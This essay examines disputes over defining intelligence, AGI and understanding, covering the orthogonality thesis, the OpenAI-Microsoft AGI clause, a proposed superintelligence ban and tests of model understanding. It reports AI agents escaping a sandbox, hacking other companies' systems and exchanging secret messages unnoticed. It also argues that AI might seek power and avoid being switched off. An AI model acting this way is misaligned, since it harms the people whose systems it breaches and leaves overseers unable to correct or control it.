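Even defenders of the orthogonality thesis have doubts about the word "intelligence". Stuart Armstrong, one of them, thinks it has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" in *Arguing orthogonality published form*. If we apply Chalmers's method of elimination and bar all these terms, the argument might go like this:

1. Developers will probably build AI that is much better than people at enough activities, such as research, hacking and persuasion, that people could not stop it from getting what it pursues.
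2. Being that good at these activities does not guarantee that it will pursue what is good for people.
3. Many of the things it might pursue would lead it to acquire power and avoid being switched off.
4. There is therefore a real chance that it will do enormous and permanent harm.

The first step still makes sense as a forecast, and people can argue about it by looking at what AI systems do and how quickly they are improving.

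The second step, that very capable AI could have bad goals, also survives, but it leaves open how likely that is. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett note that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with more capable systems usually being better aligned. There is growing evidence that this is true of current systems, but Myers and Everett attribute it largely to developers' work on safety training. They say that highly capable models without such training do not show the same alignment.

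The third step, a form of instrumental convergence, is the least secure. Müller and Cannon discuss it but do not include it in their two premises. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), no one had yet stated this claim formally in a satisfactory, general way as it applies to power, or given a formal argument for it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the claim establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. Neither paper shows that AI will not seek power, but people deciding how worried to be will learn more from this dispute than from one over the definition of intelligence.

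Häggström's disagreement with Müller and Cannon also survives, so it was never only about words. They can still disagree about whether a machine that can work out how to avoid being switched off would also drop a goal that harms people. Researchers could investigate this by giving models of different ability the same trivial goal, in a simulation where pursuing it hurts someone, and seeing which ones give it up. They would need models without safety training, or they could not tell whether ability or training made the difference. What Myers and Everett say about models without safety training counts somewhat against Müller and Cannon, though none of today's models is a superintelligence.

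### Russell and Mitchell

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, publicly debated a version of this argument in February 2021, on the Munk Debates podcast *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*. Russell argued for that claim and Mitchell against it. The Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell sat, reported that Russell used the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and family. Developers make the same mistake if they give an AI a single fixed objective, such as maximizing clicks on a web page, because that in effect tells it that nothing else matters.

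Much of the debate was about the word "intelligence". Mitchell held that a machine should be called truly intelligent only if it can work out what people want from incomplete instructions. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple task would, in Mitchell's view, lack common sense that even humans have, so its intelligence should not be called superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could plausibly have goals that were good or bad for us, and that it is very hard to put everything we mean by "good" into one objective.

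Mitchell's claim combines a definition with a prediction. The definition is that a machine which misses the point of its instructions does not count as truly intelligent, and no observation could refute it. If such a machine wrecked a country's power grid, Mitchell could still say that it was not truly intelligent, and Russell could agree but remain just as worried about other such machines.

The prediction is that any machine skilled enough to do so much damage would grasp what people meant and act on it. It is plausible that the machine would grasp what people meant, because it would have to understand them fairly well to outmanoeuvre them, and today's language models are usually good at working out what a vague request means. It is much less certain that the machine would act on that understanding, since a con artist may know exactly what his victims want and still cheat them.

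Suppose that Helen, who runs the hospital network in the earlier example, tells an AI system to stop the alarms from waking the on-call engineer, and it switches off every alarm. To find out what went wrong, she could ask a fresh copy of the system what someone giving that instruction would want. If it answers that she would want fewer false alarms and would be horrified to have none, it can understand what she means but did not act on it. If it answers that she wants only silence, it lacks the common sense that Mitchell had in mind. The hospital has no alarms in either case, but clearer instructions would probably help if the system lacks common sense and might do nothing if it can already understand what she means.

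The evidence so far on Mitchell's prediction is mixed. The OpenAI models that escaped from a sandbox in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face were clearly skilled, yet they did damage that nobody had asked for. In OpenAI's trial, however, Astra stayed within its authorised target, while the less capable model before it often did not. This fits the prediction, although a change in training could also explain it.

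Mitchell made another prediction that does not depend on how intelligence is defined. She said superintelligence was not a short-term existential risk because "we are far from reaching that stage", a position that was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now. She wanted people to pay more attention to AI surveillance, racial and gender bias in AI systems, and the use of untrustworthy systems.

Much of the public may connect intelligence with good intentions, as Mitchell's definition does. In one experiment, Myers and Everett asked people in Britain to rate an imaginary AI or human before and after a breakthrough that made it far more intelligent. They told participants to count only the ability to achieve goals as intelligence. Participants still expected the more intelligent AI to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, and they expected a bigger change in the AI than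 in the human. Even when a speaker defines the word as carefully as Bostrom does, an audience may therefore still expect a more intelligent machine to be kinder. In their earlier experiments, though, greater intelligence did not consistently make an AI seem less dangerous, so people may infer good intentions and still be wary.

### One capacity or many

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) also use Mitchell as an example in a wider account of why experts disagree. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, they argue that researchers hold two different views of intelligence, often without saying so. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. Legg and Hutter's formula is realist because it combines an agent's results in every environment into one score. Pluralists think there are many capacities,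 each suited to a particular setting, with no common scale.

Desert ants illustrate the pluralist view. They find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far they have gone and in what direction. The same method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem of finding a path in different ways, while a pluralist would say that they have different problems and that it makes no sense to ask which of them navigates more intelligently.

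Oldenburg and colleagues describe a spectrum with many positions in between, but they think the two ends lead to opposite readings of the same results:

| | Intelligence is one capacity | Intelligence is many capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do better on many tests | Models are approaching general intelligence | Developers have optimised models for those tests |
| A model plans badly | It has a missing part that engineers can add | It differs from human thinking in a basic way |
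| An ability appears suddenly | Something new has emerged | A pass mark made steady progress look sudden |
| Main risk | A superintelligence that pursues its own goals | Bias, lost jobs and misinformation, each in its own setting |

Their main example is less convincing than the table. They illustrate the realist reading with a 2023 paper by researchers who had tested GPT-4 and thought it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. They illustrate the pluralist reading with a 2021 essay by Mitchell, who quotes a comparison between such claims and saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell wrote two years before the GPT-4 paper, so she was not interpreting the same data.

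### Do the two views predict different events?

If realists and pluralists stopped using the word "intelligence", some of their remaining disagreements would not affect their predictions. For example, they might still dispute whether a language model that gives the right answer to a sum is doing arithmetic in the human sense, but both would expect it to give the right answer.

The disagreement over sudden abilities also matters less than it seems. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right to pass a test, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. Its chance of passing rises from 0.5⁵, about 3%, to 0.9⁵, about 59%. A pluralist may be right that nothing sudden happened inside the model. But if an attacker must succeed at all five steps of a computer break-in, the same improvement at each step raises the chance of a break-in from about 3% to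 59%, and the computers' owner will be concerned about that rise.

Other disagreements do involve different expectations. Realists tend to expect failures to disappear as developers improve their models, whereas pluralists expect at least some to persist. ARC Prize predicted that machines would continue to need more moves than people in unfamiliar games, but later abandoned that prediction. This is one piece of evidence for the realists, although games with fixed rules are easier to handle than the real world. The two sides should also disagree about whether improvement in one area spreads to others. If a developer trained a model only on mathematics and coding, a realist would expect it to become noticeably better at persuasion and at handling unfamiliar faults, while a pluralist would expect much less improvement in those areas.

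Neither view settles how dangerous AI is. Dung notes that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were superior in some strategically important domains. Pluralists could therefore fear a catastrophe from a system that is excellent at hacking, persuasion and planning, even if they regard these as three unrelated skills. Realists could be unworried if they agreed with Kant that greater intelligence brings better conduct. Two people who share every forecast may also set different priorities because their values differ. One might put biased court software ahead of extinction because the software is already harming people.

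Oldenburg and colleagues say that the two conceptions "generate" different assessments of risk, but they surveyed nobody and collected no forecasts. They also acknowledge that many researchers worry about both superintelligence and harm to society. The forecasting project run by Rosenberg and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the distinction explains much of the disagreement about catastrophe. Its sceptics and its worried participants largely agreed that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, but disagreed widely on the chance of an existential catastrophe. The project did not ask whether intelligence was one capacity or many, but its results show that people who largely agree about how broad AI's abilities will become can still disagree about the danger.

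Whether improvement spreads from one ability to others is still worth settling, because the answer affects what safety testers should do. If abilities tend to rise together, testers who find that a new model is much better at coding should immediately retest its hacking, persuasion and planning. If abilities rise separately, testers can infer little about its other abilities from the coding result, so they need to test each dangerous ability regularly, even when the rest of the model seems unchanged.

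## The view that definitions serve those who write them

Realists and pluralists argue about what intelligence is. Some critics of the AI industry care more about who defines it, because a definition of AGI can affect which research gets money and how much one company owes another. They think people who define AGI build their own priorities into the definition and present it as a technical matter.

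### Judgements of value in technical definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, start from the philosophical idea of a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates something, as "health" does. Anyone who writes a test for intelligence has to decide which behaviour is desirable, just as anyone who writes a test for health has to decide which states of the body are good. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when people make such choices without admitting it, but they don't regard the need to make them as a flaw.

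Psychologists have already had this argument about human intelligence. Edwin Boring remarked in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test". Later critics said the tests disadvantaged some racial groups, for instance through teachers' low expectations, and ignored how well disabled people can do in their ordinary social setting.

According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, definitions of AGI contain similar choices. Some measure financial success, such as a test proposed by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman of whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. DeepMind's levels of AGI cover only non-physical tasks, so a system could reach the top level without any physical ability, whereas a test suggested by Steve Wozniak of Apple requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models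 had achieved "the most important parts of AGI", they implied that arithmetic and factual accuracy, both weaknesses of those models, were less important, but did not explain why.

Two of these choices matter a good deal for risk. One is to test a single system working alone, as most tests do. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face were a group of over a thousand agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so a single agent's score would have revealed little about what the group could do. The other choice is to define intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goals a system has, as Legg and Hutter do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this encourages developers to build machines that cannot question their instructions, and they ask whether people might prefer machines that can. As they say, that is partly a question of values, but it is also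 a practical one, because a machine that can refuse a cruel order might also refuse to shut down.

Even definitions that look neutral involve such choices. The DeepMind team said it wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best vocabulary for one of these purposes may not be best for another, and that choosing one for assessing risks means deciding which risks matter most. The team also rejected Suleyman's test partly because pursuing it might create new dangers, so safety had been one of its criteria from the start, though it had not said so then.

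This case is stronger for some definitions than for others. A choice can have consequences for people's values even if nobody made it for that reason. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say physical tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones. But robots are expensive and break, while a test on a computer can run thousands of times overnight, so DeepMind's team may have left out physical tasks because they were inconvenient to test. The omission would still matter to anyone using the scheme to judge the danger from robots.

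### Giving up AGI as the goal

A year later, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li went further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), written with Smart and 13 other co-authors. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people assume that researchers are working towards the same thing because everyone uses the same term. Another is "generality debt". A developer who describes a tool as general can put off deciding what it is for, and therefore which tests it should pass and whom it might harm, but this work is harder to do later.

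They also say that incentives and luck often determine which goals researchers adopt. In their view, AI developers favor definitions "convenient for benchmarking or selling products" while benefiting from the pleasant associations of the word "intelligence". They count Legg and Hutter's formula among the definitions wrongly presented as value-free. They criticize ARC Prize too, saying its puzzles were meant to encourage new ideas but have become another ranking on which developers compete.

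The paper's weak point is its claim that the term "AGI" is to blame for misdirected research. Two of its examples, the long neglect of neural networks and the industry's enthusiasm for expert systems (programs built from rules that human specialists supplied), largely predate the term. Money and fashion evidently mislead AI researchers with or without it, and the paper doesn't measure how much worse the term makes the problem.

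They propose that researchers set more specific goals, accept that many goals are worthwhile, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2024 that it isn't enough for experts to publish their assumptions. They cite a study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that 89% of the government reviews of one summary for policymakers came from developed nations. Publishing the method behind an emissions figure does little for readers who lack the training in carbon accounting to see how another method would change it. The researchers want the people AI will affect to have a real say through elected representatives or citizens' assemblies (small groups of ordinary people who debate an issue), rather than through a referendum on every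 definition.

Participation can also improve the answer. In India and Nepal, community groups that looked after local forests often admitted one person per household, usually a man, although women used the forests most. Bina Agarwal found that excluding women made the groups less efficient as well as less fair. Similarly, patients and night staff may know which failures of a hospital's computers would hurt them most. They are less likely to know whether Astra can break into a browser, so participation is more useful for deciding which harms count than for estimating how likely they are.

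### What would a regulator apply?

Keeping many definitions open to public debate may leave a regulator with nothing to apply, since an official can fine a company only under a rule that was already in force. Aguilera Briones makes a version of this objection to existing comparisons of AGI definitions, which he says describe the disagreement but don't give governments a procedure for dealing with it. He proposes an audit of who wrote a definition, who profits from it, and who may certify or revise it.

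The objection counts more against endless debate than against the remedies. Researchers can pursue many goals while a legislature consults the people affected, adopts one definition for one law, and sets a date to review it. A regulator can also avoid defining intelligence by using thresholds of computation or capability, though these have their own problems. But consultation takes time, and someone who thinks a dangerous model is a few months away could reasonably prefer a crude rule now to a more legitimate one in two years.

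### Telling interest from error

A definition that serves its author may still be a good one. Aguilera Briones accepts this, but says that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from a particular verdict, just as people would distrust a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

Suppose an ice-cream company sponsors the official heat warning and persuades the weather service to issue it at 24°C. The company has an obvious interest in a low threshold, but to find out whether 24°C is too low, we would need to look at how many people fall ill at each temperature. We might find that 24°C is about right, or that a disinterested committee had previously chosen a worse number.

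Showing that a definition serves its drafters takes different evidence from showing that it is wrong. Evidence of interest includes who gains from a verdict and whether the wording changed when the gains did. Evidence of error is a case that the definition misclassifies, given its purpose. Many bad definitions also have a more innocent explanation, which is that the drafters had no good way to measure what they cared about. In that case we would expect vague wording that doesn't particularly favor anyone.

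### The AGI clause

The agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft are a good test of both charges. In a 2023 account of its structure, OpenAI said that Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. It kept its charter's standard for AGI, "most economically valuable work", and said that its own board would decide when a system had met it. The two companies have since changed the arrangement twice.

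| Date | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft had no licence to AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, but an independent panel had to verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and share of revenue would end, though its licence to models and products would continue until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

OpenAI's public reason for the original clause was that its non-profit board had a duty to humanity, so the most powerful technology should not become the property of one investor. That is a respectable reason, but the clause also let the board end Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The board would have been deciding a question in which OpenAI had a stake, and the charter's definition would have left it a lot of discretion, because nobody has settled which work is economically valuable or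 how to count "most" of it.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its early investors were entitled to receive. This is very strong evidence that financial interest shaped the definition, because the threshold was based on what OpenAI owed its investors and not on any mental ability.

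The term was meant to protect the investors' return, and profit is much easier to verify than intelligence, so the number wasn't necessarily a mistake. By Carnap's standards, the contract's "AGI" was an exact concept that served its purpose well. But it would be a terrible guide to danger, because a company could earn $100 billion from a harmless program that places advertisements, while a model that could design a pathogen might earn nothing. The mistake would be to treat the contract's "AGI" as the AGI that people fear.

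The 2025 revision dealt with the conflict of interest by adding the panel (iClarified, 2026), but the companies still had incentives to argue. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If its revenue were $30 billion a year, the payments would come to $6 billion a year, or $500 million a month. OpenAI would have wanted the panel to declare AGI as early as possible, and Microsoft would have wanted it to delay. An independent panel is fairer than an interested board, but its members would still have needed a definition, and Astra would probably have divided them as it divided other experts.

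On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. Exactly two months later, they announced terms that no longer depended on either. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, the company will go on paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, up to a cap, however far its technology advances. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) also read the new terms as the end of the AGI condition.

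Nothing in those two months settled what AGI is, but the commercial situation had been changing. OpenAI had made a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in the company, and Directions on Microsoft says that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the arrangement. OpenAI said the new agreement would bring greater predictability, and a date and a cap are more predictable than a panel's opinion on whether a machine is AGI. Both companies had excellent lawyers and better access to the evidence than almost anyone else, and they found they could reach an agreement without relying on the term.

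When Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era that September, his statement therefore did not end any of Microsoft's rights. That may be one reason he felt free to speak so loosely, since a similar statement a year earlier might have led to an expensive dispute. Microsoft's interest has also changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says that Microsoft now profits mainly as a large shareholder, so a claim that AGI has arrived may help Microsoft if it makes OpenAI more valuable.

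The charter's definition is harder to attribute to the contract, because OpenAI published it in 2018, the year before Microsoft first invested. Its emphasis on economic value may reflect what OpenAI's founders thought important, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say, but its vagueness more likely comes from the lack of a measure. The profit figure and the choice of judge are much better evidence for their view.

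### A legal definition of superintelligence

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

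*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. This second criterion would apply even to a machine that nobody considered intelligent, because it concerns what a system could bring about.

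The first part sets a low standard for superintelligence. Bostrom's superintelligence is far better than people at almost everything, but this definition requires a system only to match them in many domains. A Senate bill from July 2025 used almost the same test for AGI. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the bill described AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Little more than a year later, much the same description was applied to "superintelligence", a more frightening term.

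The wording may have become narrower by the time the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. If the word "match" was removed, a model that is exactly as good as people would be legal. But it matters more whether the law compares models with a typical adult or with the best specialists. A model that beats a typical adult in nine subjects out of ten, but the best specialist in only one, exceeds human ability by the first comparison and mostly falls short by the second. If a typical adult is the standard, Astra probably exceeds it already, and several of its rivals might too.

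As Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains, the bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these characteristics. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers.

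Some present systems are at least close to these descriptions. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Astra and the models that breached Hugging Face are obvious candidates for the description of hacking.

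Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading labs are developing now. It admits that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but says that "automate" needs no such judgement. I think it does, because a court would have to decide whether a system that does a quarter of the work can "automate" the process or only part of it. The sponsors' own press release is better evidence for Reason's conclusion. In it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", so they would find it awkward to argue later that the traits in the bill describe only future machines.

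Reason also objects that the bill would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The second objection is generally weak, since the law already bans keeping a bomb even if it has not gone off. It is stronger when the test is "could lead to", because almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. A researcher who could go to prison for recklessness would need to know which improvements count.

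The sponsors think waiting for harm would be the reckless course. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got onto the internet and were sending one another secret messages. All three companies had said they would pause or stop development if their technology outran their safeguards, but the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. They present the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word.

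People's interests don't neatly predict which side they take. Politicians gain from attention, and in Axios's view, Sanders sees an audience that wants more aggressive policy. But Cappelletti reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, although it would halt much of their employers' work. Gary Marcus, who has no sympathy for the companies' claims about AGI, opposed it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a new AI agency and is open to a temporary pause that could last years, but he thinks the permanent ban goes too far.

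The $100 billion figure matched what one side stood to receive, but nothing in this definition does. The lack of a generally accepted test of general intelligence is probably enough to explain the vague comparison with human performance. It explains the precursor traits less well, because developers and outside evaluators already measure hacking and research ability, and the drafters could have specified a test and a score. They chose broad words instead, and their press release suggests that they meant to include today's systems, which makes sense for people who want development to pause. The breadth therefore looks deliberate, and whether it is also a mistake depends on how dangerous today's systems are.

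Someone who hears about a ban on superintelligence will probably picture a machine far beyond any that exists, and may support or oppose the bill without realising that it could make current models illegal. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term that, according to Reason, the first bill uses once and never defines.

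## Whether disputes over "understanding" say anything about what machines will do

People often predict what AI will do based on whether they think it understands. Someone who says that a chatbot doesn't understand medicine may only be refusing to apply the word to a machine. They may instead be predicting that it will give bad advice to the next patient with unusual symptoms, and that prediction can turn out right or wrong.

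### What critics say is missing

One complaint is that language models have no link from words to the world. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to convey. A listener who understands a sentence has worked out that intention. A system that learns only by predicting text has access only to form, so they argue that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

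"Climbing towards NLU" uses a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and chat through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, though it has never seen anything on the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It copes with small talk, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply convincingly with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

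Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They also had it complete "Three plus five equals", and its completions included seven, six and ten. They argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which became a slogan for the critics. They meant that a model strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. Other critics relied more on models' mistakes. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected mistakes that they took as signs of a lack of understanding.

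Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed a heated dispute over whether these models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in something like the way people do. They offered no definition to settle the dispute, and raised the possibility that machines might understand differently from humans.

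The philosopher Martin Stokhof (2025) thinks it is a mistake to expect a yes or no answer to whether a machine understands something. In *On Travelling Concepts*, he treats understanding as an ability to do things properly, and says that the standard changes with how the word is used. We credit a schoolchild with understanding calculus on weaker evidence than we would want from a civil engineer. On this view, "Does Astra understand computer networks?" is an incomplete question. Astra might understand them well enough to explain a fault to a trainee at Helen's hospital but not well enough to repair one overnight.

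Stokhof's approach turns much, but not all, of the dispute into questions about abilities, which testers can investigate. He points out that cheetahs run faster than people, yet we don't regard them as competitors in athletics, because they take no part in the practice. Similarly, he thinks we attribute understanding to a machine only if it also shows a recognisably human kind of independence and does things that matter in our daily lives. Two people could therefore agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it understands.

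### Explaining a concept and using it

Exams work for people because people tend to misunderstand in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a few good answers are as informative about a machine.

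In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to say whether examples fitted a concept, produce their own examples, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

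Models that had correctly defined a concept still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce examples of it, and about as often when asked to edit them. They misclassified examples about 27.5% of the time. The published failure rate for classification is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 100%.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that this scaling only made the results harder to interpret. The criticism is fair, but the post then halved the rates for all three tasks, when Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rate. Halving the other two rates made the models look much better at producing and editing examples than they were.

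A more serious weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people make the same mistakes. They argued from examples that nobody who understood the concepts would make them. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to match experts' judgements of posts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree with an expert about whether a stranger has committed it.

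The most useful result for safety testers comes from a harder exam the researchers simulated, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples, and this finding doesn't depend on how people would have done. If Helen wants to know whether an AI system will respect the hospital's rules on who may see a patient's records, asking it to explain the rules and work through a few cases won't tell her enough.

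This may not be a permanent feature of language models. In another test, each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether its own example fitted. On a scale where 0 means perfectly consistent and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, but o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers.

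### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models like o3-mini on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take at least 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

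Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones. They did no better when the researchers gave them the method for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning, though they acknowledged that their puzzles covered only a narrow range of reasoning.

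A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the river puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the researchers had marked models down for failing to do the impossible. Lawsen also argued that the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but chose not to write out thousands of moves. One had stopped with the explanation that it wanted "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen admitted to having run too few trials for a firm result. (Lawsen credited an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.)

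Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and published a revised version without the impossible river puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they reported that models typically made their first mistake in the eight-disk puzzle at around move 40 of 255, long before running out of space. Lawsen's own corrected arithmetic gave the models enough space for about 12 disks. A tendency toward short answers could explain why a model stops early, but not why it makes an illegal move.

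Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely. The model easily solved river puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The critics were therefore right about the river puzzles, but limits on length explain at most part of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

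Small errors probably explain much of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing is 0.99³¹, or 73%, with five disks, but 0.99²⁵⁵, or 8%, with eight, and about 0.003% with ten. As with the five-digit sums discussed earlier, the score can change suddenly without a sudden change in the model. Small errors aren't the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed earlier in a 12-disk puzzle than in a 10-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues also found that removing the randomness from one model's choice of words didn't prevent the collapse.

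If occasional slips are the problem, engineers can try to catch them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It also acknowledges that individual models fail beyond five or six disks. *LEAD* (2026) uses the puzzle to separate mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in keeping track of where the disks are. An engineer would probably learn more from that distinction than from a judgment about whether the model understands the puzzle.

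Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools such as programming. They compared their tests to an exam in which students must do integration by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see what the students understand. That is a good reason to exclude tools when studying a model's reasoning. But someone judging the danger from an AI system needs to know what it can do with the tools it will have, and most attackers would let it write a program.

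### What the press took the puzzles to show

The Guardian reported the Apple study's finding of a "complete collapse" on hard tasks. In an opinion piece for the same paper, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus presented this as evidence that companies had "wildly oversold" their models. Tangermann's *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper That Pours Cold Water* applied the criticism to "the Entire AI Industry". Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* included a section headed "Reasoning models unlikely to reach AGI, expert says", though it noted that several labs had released slightly better models since the tests.

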